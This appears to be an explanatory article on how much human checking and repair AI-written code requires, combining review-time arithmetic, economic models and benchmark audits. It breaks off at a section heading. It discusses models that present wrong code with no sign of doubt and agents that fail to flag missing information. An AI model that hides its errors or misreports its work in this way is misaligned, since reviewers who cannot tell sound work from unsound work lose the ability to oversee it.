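# Human review of AI-written software: how much checking and repair automation leaves to people

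## The argument and its arithmetic

Human review of AI-written software means inspecting the code, correcting its errors, and deciding whether it can go into use. Programmers have reviewed one another's code for decades. But since about 2025, AI systems have been able to turn a written request into a finished change to a program within minutes, and reading the code now takes longer than writing it.

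Many people predict from this that developers will spend less of their time producing software and more of it finding and repairing AI systems' mistakes. This prediction often comes with a claim about purchasing, that the main effect of choosing the strongest model at its highest setting is to reduce the amount left to repair. Simple arithmetic is enough to examine both claims, and it depends on the fact that a better model affects checking and repairing very differently.

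### How a change reaches users

A program exists as text files, its source code, which a team keeps together in a repository. In an invented example, an online shop refunds the price of a returned item but forgets the sales tax. Someone reports the fault as an issue, an entry in the team's task list, and a developer takes it on. The routine from there is much the same everywhere. *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (2026), an economic study by Demirer, Musolff and Yang of more than 100,000 developers on the code-hosting site GitHub, describes it. The developer works on a branch, a separate line of the code where unfinished work doesn't affect anyone else, and records each coherent step as a commit, a described and reversible change. When the refund code seems to work, the developer opens a pull request, a proposed set of changes for others to inspect. Colleagues read it, a step called code review,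 and may ask for revisions. If they are satisfied, they merge it into the main version of the program. Later the team packages the main version as a numbered release, and customers' refunds begin to include the tax.

Automated tests run along the way. These small programs feed the refund code known inputs and compare the results with the right answers, so they catch only the faults somebody thought to test for.

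For a long time, code review kept up with code writing without anyone planning it. Osmani (2026), in the practitioner's essay *Agentic Code Review*, attributes this to luck, in that experienced engineers could read code faster than their junior colleagues could write it. Reviewers also learned how the whole system fitted together by reading each other's changes. An agent can now produce a thousand lines in less time than a person needs for a paragraph, while human reading speed has not changed.

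### Coding agents, models and effort

AI entered this process by helping developers type code. GitHub Copilot, launched in June 2022, suggested the next few lines as a developer wrote. From early 2025, tools could take a request in plain language, edit several files and run the tests while the developer watched and approved. In May 2025 GitHub released an agent that can be assigned an issue, as a colleague would be. Running on a cloud machine, it finds the relevant code, edits it, runs tests and puts the result into a draft pull request, so the developer comes back to a complete proposal. From here on, "coding agent" means an AI system that carries out a software task over many steps with little or no supervision while it works. Demirer and colleagues point out that the same product can often run with or without close supervision, so the line is blurry in practice. The distinction matters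 for review because nobody wrote the agent's code by hand or watched it being written.

Two settings, the model and the effort level, affect how good the draft is likely to be. *Choosing a Claude model and effort level in Claude Code* (2026), a guide from Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, explains the difference. The model is a fixed set of learned numbers that determines the range of problems the system can handle. The effort level controls how much work the model does on a given request, including how many files it reads, whether it runs the tests and how often it double-checks before it returns. The guide recommends a stronger model if the current one had all the relevant information, clearly tried and still failed, and a higher effort level if it skipped a file or never ran the tests.

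Anthropic's *Effort*, the technical documentation for the effort control, lists five levels from "low" to "max". For Claude Fable 5.2, it recommends starting at "high", which already provides most of the gain in capability. Gains above that level are uneven, and "max" is slower and costs more than the level below it, often for only a small gain. The advice to buy the strongest model at its highest effort therefore combines two choices, the model and the effort level, and Anthropic itself is unenthusiastic about the final step up to "max".

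### The premises

Taken apart, the argument looks like this.

1. AI systems write most first drafts of software.
2. Some share of those drafts is wrong, or unfit for use.
3. Nothing reliable marks the wrong ones.
4. People must therefore check every draft, and repair the ones they find to be wrong.
5. A stronger model, or more effort, lowers the share of wrong drafts.

Few people dispute that some drafts fail, though the measured share varies greatly with the task and the judge. The argument depends more on the claim that nothing marks the failed drafts, and the way language models write gives a reason to expect this. A model repeatedly chooses a probable next fragment of text. Anthropic explains that when a model calls a function that does not exist, it has produced a sequence that looks plausible from its training, and no lookup has failed. The same process produces invented and correct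 calls, in the same format. A confident error is a wrong output that the model presents as correct, with no sign of doubt. Measurement is needed to establish how often models do signal doubt and whether those signals are reliable.

Agent-written code also usually comes without the reasoning behind it. A human author could explain why the refund function rounds down. An agent may well have reasoned about the rounding, but Osmani observes that the tools usually discard that reasoning once the change is complete, so the reviewer has to reconstruct it. *The bottleneck isn't writing code anymore. It's understanding it*, a post on the software-engineering blog threedots.tech, describes a feature that looked simple but came back as 50,000 lines. The code seemed to work, but its developer still had to rebuild the context that writing it by hand would have supplied. The developer warns that reviewers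 in this position miss bugs no human author would have introduced.

The "must" in the fourth step is the weakest word in the argument, because it holds only where a missed error would do serious damage. The same developer leaves much presentation code unread, so long as the page looks right and works, and Osmani sets the depth of review by how much would break if the change were bad. By that standard, a payment system needs much more reading than a side project with a dozen users, even if agents wrote the code for both.

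The prediction involves two quantities that people tend to confuse. Residual work is the triage and repair that people must do because an output was wrong or unfit. Review load is all the time people spend checking output, including output that turns out to be right. Suppose an agent submits ten changes to the shop's code and three are wrong. The residual work is three repairs, and the review load is ten readings. A better model that gets nine changes right reduces the repairs to one, but people still have to read all ten because they don't know in advance which nine are right. The claim about buying the strongest model is about residual work.

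### Earlier versions of the idea

The worry predates AI coding by about forty years. In *Ironies of Automation*, Bainbridge (1983) wrote about chemical plants and aircraft flight decks, where computers had taken over routine control. She argued that a designer who distrusts human operators and tries to remove them still leaves them the tasks the designer could not work out how to automate. These tasks are an arbitrary collection, chiefly watching the machine and taking over when it fails. People cannot keep effective watch for more than about half an hour on a display where almost nothing happens, and the skills needed to take over decay with disuse. If the computer is there because it decides better and faster than the operator, the operator also cannot verify its decisions as they happen and can only judge whether they look acceptable.

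Two details in her paper apply directly to software. She cites an experiment in which people performed worse with computer help, because they still made the decisions themselves and checking the computer added to their workload. She also noticed that automatic control can hide a fault by compensating for it until the trend is beyond control, and concluded that "automatic systems should fail obviously", a rule that a confident error breaks. Her findings about vigilance apply less well to software, since a control-room operator must react within seconds or minutes, while a pull request can wait for hours.

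In *Ghost Work*, Gray and Suri (2019) describe their five-year study of online pieceworkers in the United States and India who label images, judge flagged posts and do other tasks that software can't do well enough. They use the phrase "paradox of automation's last mile" to describe how attempts to eliminate human labour keep creating new tasks for humans. As systems learn to do one thing, their builders move on to something harder and workers follow, so better software does not gradually use up the work left to people.

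Gray and Suri give the example of an Uber driver who shaves off his beard. His morning selfie no longer matches the photograph on file, so the software suspends his account, and a worker in Hyderabad compares the two pictures and clears him before his passenger notices. By their figures, about one in every hundred Uber pickups in the United States involves a check of this kind. The other ninety-nine need no human comparison because the software sends a case to a person only when its confidence is low. Without that signal, someone would have to compare all hundred pairs of photographs. A team is in roughly that position if its coding agents present good and bad changes in the same way.

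### Human time per task

The average human time that one delegated task consumes is

T = g + r + p[dc + (1 − d)L]

The person always spends g and r. The draft is wrong with probability p. If it is wrong, checking catches the error with probability d, and the person must repair it. Otherwise it becomes an escaped error, one that passes review and causes problems when it surfaces later. The values below are invented for illustration.

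| Symbol | Meaning | Invented value |
|---|---|---|
| g | time to specify the task | 10 minutes |
| r | time to check the draft | 20 minutes |
| p | share of drafts that are wrong | 30% or 10% |
| d | share of errors that checking catches | 80% |
| c | time to repair a caught error | 60 minutes |
| L | later cost of an escaped error | 300 minutes |

With the weaker model, which gets 30% of drafts wrong, human time is 10 + 20 + 0.3 × (0.8 × 60 + 0.2 × 300), or 62.4 minutes. With the stronger model, which gets 10% wrong, it is 40.8 minutes. Doing the task by hand takes 120 minutes in this example, so delegation saves 57.6 minutes with the weaker model and 79.2 with the stronger. The stronger model fails a third as often, but human time falls by only about a third, because the time that depends on errors drops by two thirds, from 32.4 minutes to 10.8, while the other 30 minutes stay the same.

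Those 30 minutes also limit the speedup over working by hand to fourfold, because even a model that never erred would require half an hour of specifying and checking for as long as people went on checking it. In *Counting the Bandages*, Lijo (2026) proves the same limit in general form, using a closely related model that adds the time spent waiting for the AI. Automatic checks would reduce r but not g because, as *The Novelty Bottleneck* (2026) explains, someone can know that an output is wrong without knowing what the right output would be.

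*GDPval* (2025), OpenAI's test of AI models on professional tasks from many occupations, calculates the time a task takes with AI by adding the model's running time, an expert's review time, and the time to redo the task by hand whenever the result falls short. Experts needed 404 minutes on average to do a task and 109 to review one. GPT-5, by now an old model, produced drafts 90 times faster than the experts worked, but including review and redoing cut the speedup to 1.12 times. Assuming that every failure means starting again from nothing is harsh, and Lijo recalculated with failures requiring anything from no extra work to a full redo. This gave a speedup between 1.12 and 3.56 times. Even an instant, flawless model could reach only about 3.7 times if review still took 109 minutes. GDPval's calculation leaves out the time spent writing the request and the errors that reviewers miss, and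 OpenAI's researchers acknowledge that it also omits the cost of catastrophic mistakes.

The formula covers one task, but when tasks take less time, people usually do more of them. Suppose a developer spends an eight-hour day on delegated work, using the invented values. If 30% of drafts are wrong, the developer completes 7.7 tasks, spending 77 minutes specifying them, 154 checking drafts and 249 dealing with errors, including later work on errors that checking missed. If 10% are wrong, the developer completes 11.8 tasks, spending 118 minutes on specifying, 235 on checking and 127 on errors. With the better model, time lost to errors falls by about half and time spent checking rises by about half. Under these assumptions, the consequences of automation do fill a developer's day, as predicted, but with good models the largest share of the time goes to reading code that is mostly correct.

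### What marked errors would be worth

If the weaker model, which is wrong 30% of the time, reliably marked its own errors, a reviewer would need two minutes per draft to look for a mark. Only marked drafts would need the full check and repair, so the average time per draft would be 10 + 2 + 0.3 × (20 + 60) = 36 minutes.

| Case | Specify | Check | Repair | Escaped errors | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
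| 30% wrong, no marks | 10 | 20 | 14.4 | 18 | 62.4 |
| 10% wrong, no marks | 10 | 20 | 4.8 | 6 | 40.8 |
| 30% wrong, every error marked | 10 | 8 | 18 | 0 | 36 |
| By hand | – | – | – | – | 120 |

A model that fails 30% of the time but marks every failure leaves people less work than one that fails 10% of the time and marks none. A model that marks none of its failures would need an error rate of about 5.6% to match it. This is the main reason to consider confident errors separately from errors in general.

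The result depends on how reliably the model marks its errors. If it marks only half of them and the two-minute glance misses the rest, the time required is 69 minutes, so developers who rely on the marks would spend longer than those who ignore them and check everything. The marks save time only if they cover more than 60% of the errors, and that figure assumes no false alarms, each of which would add a 20-minute check of sound work.

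### Whether to check, and whether to delegate

So far the developer has checked every unmarked draft. Skipping the check saves 20 minutes but lets every error through, so the total time is 10 + 300p minutes. With 30% of drafts wrong, that is 100 minutes, compared with 62.4 with the check. With 10% wrong, it is 40 minutes, compared with 40.8. Skipping takes less time once the error rate falls below 10.4%, so on these numbers the stronger model has just reached the point where reading every draft stops being worthwhile. If an escaped error later takes up fifty hours instead of five, that threshold drops below 1%. A better model can therefore reduce review work after all, but it does so by making it reasonable to skip the check, and the error rate at which that becomes reasonable depends on how serious an escaped error is.

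A team also has to measure a model's error rate. In Lijo's example, checking stops being worthwhile once the error rate falls to about 0.85%. To establish with 95% confidence that a model's rate is that low, a team would have to audit 352 drafts of the same kind and find no errors.

Unlike the formula, his model lets r and d change together, because a person can choose how long to check and checking longer catches more errors. Someone who balances the two sensibly will spend less time checking as the model improves, with each tenfold fall in the error rate saving the same number of minutes. As long as checking remains worthwhile, the rate of escaped errors doesn't change, so a better model makes the work, in Lijo's words, "faster, not cleaner". Holding r at 20 minutes therefore understates the time a stronger model saves, and the formula's steady fall in escaped errors may be too optimistic.

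Delegation stops saving time when T exceeds the time the task takes by hand. For the two-hour task, the error rate would have to pass 83%. The limit is that high mostly because the task is long compared with the check. If the same job takes an hour by hand, the limit falls to 28%, and delegating to the weaker model takes longer than doing it by hand, at 62.4 minutes against 60. If it takes half an hour, specifying and checking use up the whole saving, so no model is good enough. The management professor Ethan Mollick makes the same point in One Useful Thing's *Management as AI superpower*. He says an hour's task that needs thirty minutes of checking is worth handing over only if success is very likely, while a ten-hour task leaves time for several failed attempts.

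With 30% of drafts wrong, delegating the two-hour task also stops saving time once the check takes more than about 78 minutes, and an agent that returns thousands of lines can make the check that long. One engineer interviewed for *When Review Alone No Longer Scales* (2026) estimated that manual review takes three to four times as long as generating the code. Errors that escape the check can also cancel the savings. This happens with the weaker model when an escaped error takes more than 21 hours to fix, and with the stronger model when it takes more than 71. All these comparisons slightly favor writing code by hand, because they assume that hand-written code is correct and needs no reviewer, which no experienced team would assume.

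The person who decides how much to check often does not bear the consequences of missed errors. A developer whose mistakes land on another team months later might leave L out of the weaker model's sum, in which case checking takes 44.4 minutes and not checking takes 10. In this invented example, skipping the check saves the developer 34 minutes but loses the firm almost 38. *Delegation and Verification under AI* (Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi, 2026) studies this gap formally, with workers who choose between doing the task, delegating it with checks and delegating it without them. A small difference in how well a worker catches errors can abruptly change which choice is best. Workers who are poor at catching errors may rationally delegate too much and check too little, without laziness or misplaced trust, and leave their employer worse off than before it had the AI.

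## Economic models in which human checking limits output

A calculation for a single task leaves out the later stages before release, and one slow stage can delay everything after it. Economists call this the weak-link idea. Michael Kremer gave it a well-known form in 1993, in a theory named after the O-ring, the rubber seal whose failure destroyed the space shuttle Challenger. In Kremer's theory the qualities of the tasks multiply, so one task done at half quality halves the value of the whole product, however well people do the rest. Charles Jones later applied similar reasoning to the growth of entire economies. Recent models of AI build on this work, but their predictions differ for the people at the slow stage.

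### Code that counts only after review

Demirer and colleagues treat software as a production line with six stages: lines of code, files, commits, pull requests, projects and releases. Each stage combines what arrives from the stage before with new effort. Where an AI system does the work of a stage, its useful contribution is

min(a, φh)

Here a is the amount the AI produces, h is the time people spend reviewing it, and φ is the amount one hour of review can cover. Only the smaller of a and φh counts as output. Suppose an agent opens 30 pull requests in a day, each takes 20 minutes to review, and the team has six hours for review. Then φ is three per hour and only 18 pull requests count, and a faster agent would not raise that total. The other 12 contribute nothing. If each review took ten minutes, φ would be six per hour and all 30 would count.

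That is stricter than actual practice, since teams do merge code that nobody has read, and some of it works. But it is a useful way to state the claim about buying the strongest model. Demirer and colleagues treat φ as a measure of AI quality, but fewer mistakes raise φ only if they lead people to spend less time on each review.

The model also shows how much of a gain at one stage reaches the next, which economists call pass-through. If output at one stage rises by a factor A, and people put the same effort as before into the next stage, output there rises by the factor

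G = [θA^ρ + (1 − θ)]^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ − 1)/σ

The weight θ measures how heavily a stage depends on what it receives from the stage before. At first, 1% more of that input raises the stage's output by θ%. The elasticity of substitution, σ, measures how easily extra code can make up for missing review. If σ is above 1, plentiful code can largely compensate. If σ is below 1, code and review are complements, so more of one is of limited use without more of the other.

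Demirer and colleagues estimate from developers' records that σ is 0.25, which makes ρ equal to −3. Take θ = 0.5 as an illustration. Doubling the code gives 0.5 × 1/8 + 0.5 = 0.5625 inside the brackets, and output at the next stage rises by about 21%. If the code grows without limit, the first term vanishes and G reaches its ceiling:

(1 − θ)^(σ/(σ − 1))

With these values the ceiling is 1.26, a gain of 26%, so the first doubling provides most of the gain possible from any amount of code. If the next stage has the same θ and σ, the gain falls from 26% to 10%. A tool therefore helps more when it enters closer to release. Autocomplete works on lines of code, five stages before release, while an agent that opens pull requests starts only two stages before.

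The ceiling is sensitive to θ, whose value here is a guess. At θ = 0.9, doubling the code raises the next stage's output by 68%, and unlimited code raises it by 115%. The formula also holds later human effort fixed. Demirer and colleagues acknowledge that this is a significant simplification, because developers who write less code can review more. If effective review effort doubled along with the code, output would double too. The ceiling therefore applies only to a given amount and speed of review, and anything that speeds up review raises it.

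### Longer chains and fewer checks

A firm can also change how often people check. *Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work* (Demirer, Horton and colleagues, 2026) models this choice by dividing a job into consecutive steps. A person can do a step by hand, or let an AI system do it and check the result. The AI can also do several steps in a row, with a person checking only the final result. In the paper's example, a data scientist asks for a report. The AI finds the data, analyzes them and drafts the text, and the data scientist checks only the draft.

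The expected human time for a chain is

t / (q₁ × q₂ × … × qₙ)

where t is the time to prompt the AI and check one attempt at the final step, and each q is the probability that the AI gets one of the steps right. The person repeats the attempt until it succeeds, so dividing by the chance of success gives the average total.

Suppose a job has three steps and a person spends 30 minutes on each attempt, whether it covers one step or all three. If the AI gets each step right 90% of the time, checking the steps separately takes 3 × 30/0.9 = 100 minutes, while checking once at the end takes 30/0.9³, or about 41 minutes. If it gets each step right only half the time, separate checks take 180 minutes and a single check at the end takes 240. Checking once is faster when the success rate per step is above about 58%. A stronger model can therefore reduce review as well as repairs, because it becomes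 sensible to give the model larger pieces of work and check them once.

The time a job takes also depends on whether the steps suited to AI are next to each other. Demirer and colleagues describe a ten-step job in which each step takes five units of time by hand and one unit to manage through an AI. The AI always succeeds at the five easy steps but succeeds at the five hard ones only one time in ten, so a person does the hard steps by hand. If easy and hard steps alternate, the person has to check each easy step separately and the job takes 30 units. If the easy steps are together, one check covers all five and the job takes 26. In data on American occupations, people tend to hand neighboring steps to AI, which fits this pattern, though a GPT model supplied the order of the steps.

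Better models can also lead a firm to reorganize work suddenly. In another of their examples, the first step is short but needs an expert and is hard for AI, while the second is long and easy. Let α be the probability that the AI completes a step of standard difficulty. Below α = 0.25, it is cheapest for people to do both steps by hand, at a cost of 18. Between 0.25 and 0.77, the firm uses AI only for the easy step, and the cost falls gradually to about 12.5. Above 0.77, it is cheapest to have AI do both steps in a chain under one less skilled worker, and the cost falls steeply towards 2. A firm could see modest savings from several generations of models and then redesign its jobs after the next one.

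That last arrangement relies on a strong assumption that the worker recognizes every failure. At α = 0.77 the whole chain succeeds only about 16% of the time, so the worker goes through six attempts on average and has to reject five. Some of those failures are in the expert step, which this worker lacks the skill to do. The formula has no term for errors the worker misses, so it understates the chain's cost if the worker accepts confident errors. One check at the end also covers the earlier steps only if their faults are visible there. For example, a refund page can show the right total while an earlier step has left customers' card details unprotected.

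### Cheap to automate, expensive to verify

Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026), in *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, extend the argument to the whole economy. (AGI, artificial general intelligence, usually means AI that can match people at most intellectual work.) They give every task two costs. The cost to automate it is its complexity divided by the product of computing power and accumulated knowledge, so it falls as either of them grows. The cost to verify the result is

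w × t / S

where w is an expert's pay, t is the time that passes before an error would show, and S is the expert's stock of experience. Computing power appears nowhere in this second formula. The delay t varies enormously. A compiler, the program that translates source code into a form a computer can run, reports some errors within milliseconds, while a bad investment may take years to reveal itself. Catalini and colleagues count the whole delay as a cost because somebody has to answer for the result all that time, even if reading it took ten minutes.

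A task is worth automating if AI does it for less than a person's wage. A firm can afford to verify the task if the check costs less than its budget for checking. These two tests divide work into four zones. The software examples here are invented.

| Zone | Automation | Verification | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe industrial | cheap | affordable | converting dates between two known formats |
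| Runaway risk | cheap | too expensive | a huge rewrite whose security flaws may surface years later |
| Human artisan | expensive | affordable | controls for an unusual machine that plainly work or don't |
| Pure tacit | expensive | too expensive | deciding what a product should become over ten years |

Cheaper computing moves tasks from the artisan zone into the safe zone, and from the tacit zone into the risk zone, where firms have a reason to deploy the output unchecked. Suppose a check costs $1,000 and finds every error, one change in ten has an error, and each error does $50,000 of damage, of which the firm bears $5,000 and its customers the rest. The check prevents $5,000 of damage on average but saves the firm only $500, so the firm skips it. This leaves its customers worse off, just as careless checking by workers leaves their employer worse off in the model by Huang and colleagues.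 Catalini and colleagues propose legal liability and compulsory insurance to make checking worth the firm's money.

Another worry is that the supply of reviewers could shrink in the longer term. People learn to judge code largely by writing it, and agents now take over the routine work that gives junior developers that practice. Catalini and colleagues call this the "Missing Junior Loop". In the simplest version of their model, the stock of experience settles at the share of time people spend on hands-on work and practice, divided by the rate at which experience fades. If people spend half their time on hands-on work and experience fades by 10% a year, the stock settles at 5. If agents reduce hands-on work to a tenth of people's time, it settles at 1, and at unchanged pay every check costs five times as much. Deliberate practice in simulations could replace the lost experience, but somebody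 would have to pay for hours that produce nothing to sell. Experienced reviewers add to the pressure, because their corrections become training data for the next model.

### Whether checking can get much cheaper

These gloomier predictions depend on the cost of verification staying high, which is partly a result of how Catalini and colleagues define verification. They reclassify a check as execution once a team turns it into a measurement, such as an automated test, so the checks still called verification are almost by definition the difficult ones. A team whose tests take over nine tenths of its reviewers' former work has saved many hours, even if the last tenth takes as long as ever.

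Tools that let an expert see what an agent did can shorten the delay t in Catalini and colleagues' formula. They also describe "easy verification", where checking an answer is much easier than understanding how the AI reached it, and give mathematical proofs and protein structures as examples. Many software results can be checked this way. For example, anyone can confirm that a list is in alphabetical order without reading the program that sorted it. A requirement that nobody wrote down is much harder to verify. If the shop should refund shipping as well as tax but nobody said so, every test will pass even if the program refunds only the tax.

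The prediction about junior staff depends on treating reviewers' pay as fixed, so that a loss of experience makes checking more expensive. Elsewhere in the paper, Catalini and colleagues suppose that experts' pay rises faster than their efficiency. Under that assumption, the same formula makes a check by a more experienced person cost more, so a loss of experience would lower the calculated cost of each check. That seems the wrong conclusion about a shortage of experts, and it suggests that the formula leaves out how many errors a less experienced reviewer would miss.

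AI reviewers could reduce the cost of checking further. Catalini and colleagues warn that an AI reviewer will share blind spots with the AI that wrote the code, but they assume the penalty for this is large and do not measure it. On balance, the case that checking will always be costly looks weak for work with clear right answers and fairly strong for work whose requirements are vague or whose failures take years to appear. The cost of checking matters for output because, in the production-line model, halving the time each review takes doubles φ, which doubles what the stage can deliver when code is plentiful.

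### People as handlers of exceptions

People do not need to read everything if the AI brings them only the cases it cannot handle. Firms have long organized human work this way. Alfred Sloan, who ran General Motors, wrote in 1924 that routine details never reached him and that he worked on exceptions. In 2000 the economist Luis Garicano turned the practice into a theory of knowledge hierarchies, in which workers try every problem first and pass the ones they cannot solve to more knowledgeable colleagues, who spend their scarce time only on hard cases.

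Ide and Talamàs (2024), in *Artificial Intelligence in the Knowledge Economy*, add AI to this theory. If a worker can solve a share z of problems alone, and each request for help takes up a fraction h of the time one task takes, then one expert can support

n = 1 / (h(1 − z))

workers. With h = 0.25, an expert can support about 13 agents that solve 70% of their problems, or 40 agents that solve 90%. This is the most optimistic version of the claim for stronger models, since cutting the failure rate to a third lets each person oversee three times as many agents.

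People's roles depend on the AI's level of knowledge. If it is about the same as the former workers', the most knowledgeable people move to solving the problems that AI workers cannot solve. If it matches the former experts', the AI also answers questions, and the less knowledgeable of those experts return to routine work. So only people with more knowledge than the AI handle its exceptions. Under the pay formula that Ide and Talamàs derive, anyone in this group who can solve every problem earns the same however good the AI becomes, short of perfection, while the others in this group earn less as it improves.

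All of this holds only if a worker asks for help on exactly the problems it cannot solve. An agent that makes confident errors does not ask, so the expert has to check every result. The formula then becomes n = 1/(r + h(1 − z)), where r is the time to check one result. The figures in the table apply when r is a tenth of the time a task takes and the check finds every error.

| Share solved alone | Agents per expert if they report every failure | Agents per expert if the expert checks everything |
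|---|---|---|
| 70% | 13.3 | 5.7 |
| 90% | 40 | 8 |
| 99% | 400 | 9.8 |

If agents report their failures, experts handle only those exceptions, and the number of agents per expert grows without limit as the AI improves. If failures go unreported, experts have to inspect the work to find them. The number of agents per expert then can never pass ten, and most of the benefit of a stronger model disappears.

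Early evidence suggests that agents often fail to ask for information they need. *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)* (2026) tested whether agents noticed when necessary information was withheld. The agents passed 75–89% of the tasks when they had complete information, but only 4–24% when they had to decide whether to ask for it. Failing to notice a missing fact differs from failing to notice a mistake, but either way a person receives unsound work with no warning. Asking about everything would not solve the problem, because answering the questions can take longer than doing the job by hand.

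Escalation also needs someone who can solve the difficult case. In *Knowing When to Ask for Help* (2026), a small coding model could pass tasks to a larger one, but the larger model tended to fail on the same hard tasks, so passing them on solved fewer than it might have. Both were small, older models, and a human expert's failures may overlap less with an agent's. Even so, exceptions may take a disproportionate share of a capable expert's time. *The Last Human Gate* (2026) points out that a success rate on routine cases does not show whether the remaining cases take longer than average. If the hardest tenth of cases used to take 40% of a team's hours, automating the other nine tenths saves at most 60%. Ide and Talamàs leave this out by assuming that every request for help takes the same amount of time.

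### Remaining tasks as complements

*O-Ring Automation* (Gans and Goldfarb, 2026) gives economic reasons to expect automation to leave people something better than the arbitrary set of leftovers Bainbridge described. It keeps Kremer's assumption that the qualities of tasks multiply, and adds a worker who divides a fixed amount of time among the tasks. When a machine takes over one task, the worker has more time for the others and does them better, which the paper calls the "focus" mechanism.

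In an invented example, a developer has eight hours to write and review a program. The quality of each task is a tenth of the hours spent on it, and the quality of the result is the two multiplied together. Four hours on each gives 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.16. If an agent writes the code, the developer can review for all eight hours at a quality of 0.8. The agent is then worth using if its quality exceeds 0.2, half the developer's own 0.4. If its quality is 0.9, the result is 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72. An extra hour of review now adds 0.09 to the result instead of 0.04, so the agent has more than doubled the marginal value of the developer's time.

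In Gans and Goldfarb's model, comparing people and machines one task at a time gives the wrong answer, because automating one task changes the return on automating the rest. Firms may have to automate several tasks together or none, even if machines improve smoothly. The chaining model also predicts sudden changes, but because automating neighboring steps saves on checks between them. Workers' income can rise while automation is partial, since better machines make the remaining human tasks more valuable. Gans and Goldfarb conclude that forecasts overstate job losses if they just add up the tasks that AI could do.

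The conflict with the bottleneck models is limited, because in the production-line model, too, plentiful code makes each hour of review worth more. The shortage of review time that limits output also makes reviewers more valuable. The focus mechanism, however, works only if people spend the freed time doing the remaining tasks better. A firm may instead have its agents write five times as many changes, leaving reviewers less time for each one than before. The gain in value also goes to people who can already review well, which is little help to a junior developer who would have learned by writing the code.

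## Benchmarks: how often AI work is acceptable, and what stronger models change

The time formula used invented values for p, the share of drafts that are wrong. Benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks used to compare AI models, come closest to measuring p. Their results depend heavily on who or what decides that a draft is wrong. Until recently, automated tests usually judged coding drafts. In 2026 several groups relied instead on the judgment of people who accept or reject such work, and the models did worse.

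### Code that passes its tests

SWE-bench Verified was the usual benchmark for coding models until early 2026. Each of its 500 problems comes from a real issue in one of 12 open-source Python projects. The model receives the text of the issue and the code as it stood before the fix, and writes a change. It never sees the tests used to grade that change. Some of them fail on the old code and must pass on the new code, and the rest check that everything else still works. By early 2026 the best score was 80.9%, but passing the tests doesn't show that a change needs no human work.

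METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, tested that reading with four maintainers, the developers who approve changes to these projects. They reviewed 296 AI-written pull requests from three of the 12 projects. Nearly all had passed the tests. METR mixed in 47 human-written fixes that the projects had merged years earlier, and did not tell the maintainers who or what had written each change. The maintainers accepted only 68% of the human fixes, so METR counted a 68% acceptance rate as a perfect score. Even with this adjustment, the maintainers would have rejected roughly half of the AI changes that passed the tests.

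The maintainers accepted only 68% of the human fixes, even though somebody had already judged all of them good enough. On average they still rated these fixes as about 90% of the way to being mergeable, so many of the rejections must have been over small things. The result of any acceptability test depends partly on the reviewer.

METR's study also has limitations. The agents had one attempt and no feedback, whereas a human contributor would revise after comments. The maintainers could not run the projects' usual automatic checks, and the newest model was Claude Sonnet 4.5, from 2025. METR says it isn't claiming a limit on what agents can do, and the study's rejection rate of one half is a poor estimate of how often a maintainer would reject a current agent's work. The study is still good evidence that test-based scores overstate how much work is ready to merge.

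SWE-bench Verified lost its value for further reasons, which OpenAI set out in *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026). OpenAI had engineers audit 138 problems that its o3 model did not solve consistently, and 59.4% of them turned out to have serious faults in the tests or the description. The commonest fault was a test that insisted on a detail nobody had asked for. In one problem the tests loaded a function called `get_annotation`, a name that appears nowhere in the issue, so a correct fix with a differently named function failed. (METR's maintainers found a wrongly rejected fix in only one of the 27 issues they checked for this. But OpenAI had gone looking among the problems a model kept failing, which is where faulty tests would collect.)

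The other flaw was that models had memorized some of the tasks, because the projects are public and models train on public code. Given a short hint, GPT-5.2 reproduced the exact human fix for one task, and every leading model that OpenAI tested could reproduce the fix or details of the task description for at least some tasks. OpenAI stopped reporting scores on the benchmark in February 2026 and recommended a successor, SWE-Bench Pro.

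The best pass rate on SWE-Bench Pro rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. OpenAI then audited that benchmark too, estimated in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* that about 30% of its tasks were broken, and withdrew its recommendation. Some of the broken tests were too strict, and others were so lax that an incomplete fix could pass. Strict tests make p look too high, while lax tests and memorized answers make it look too low. Nobody can tell from the score alone which effect is larger.

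### Changes a maintainer would merge

Cognition, the company behind the coding agent Devin, built its FrontierCode benchmark around whether a project's maintainer would merge a change. According to *Introducing FrontierCode* (Lu, Pan and colleagues, 2026), more than 20 open-source developers wrote tasks for projects they maintain, spending over 40 hours on each task. For every task, the maintainer lists criteria and marks as blockers those that a change must meet to be merged. A change that fails any blocker scores zero. Any other change receives a weighted score across all the criteria, including those, such as readability, that would not stop a merge.

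Ordinary tests check some of the criteria, and an AI grader judges others, such as whether the code follows the project's conventions. For one check, the grading system runs the agent's new tests on the original, faulty code. They should fail there, because tests that pass on the faulty code don't detect the fault.

One FrontierCode task shows that code can work and still be unacceptable. The agent has to create a single function for printing warnings and use it everywhere in a program. For warnings several lines long, Claude Opus 4.8 sent the first line through the new function and printed the remaining lines directly to the error output. Users would see the same text, but the maintainer had made this a blocker because if somebody later changes where the function sends warnings, the first line of each of these messages will go to one place and the rest to another. The repair would take a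 minute or two, yet the change scores zero, the same as one that doesn't work at all. FrontierCode scores therefore indicate something about how often a person has to step in, but very little about how long the repair takes.

The current version, described in Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026), has 43% more blockers than its predecessor. Its model solutions change an average of 89% more lines of code than those in version 1.1. The requests are informal, and the agent has to work out what the maintainer would expect. For example, if a request mentions a bug that also exists in neighboring code, a thorough agent fixes it in both places.

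Anthropic's product page *Claude Fable 5.2* reports a score of 49.1% for that model, the highest of the five models compared. The table also lists scores from Cognition and from the Remote Labor Index, a test of freelance work.

| Model | FrontierCode 1.1 | FrontierCode 2.0 | Remote Labor Index |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | – | 49.1% | 41.3% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 54.6% | 45.5% | 21.3% |
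| GPT-6 Astra | 53.3% | 42.8% | 20.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 50.9% | 32.4% | 17.9% |
| SWE-2 | 50.0% | 23.9% | – |
| Kimi K3 | 44.2% | 17.7% | – |

The share of changes that maintainers would accept must be at least as high as the 49.1% score, and is probably higher, because a change can clear every blocker and still lose marks for style. Cognition has a commercial interest in the ranking because SWE-2 is its own model, but this doesn't seem to have helped SWE-2 much, since its score halved when the harder version came out.

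### Work a client would accept

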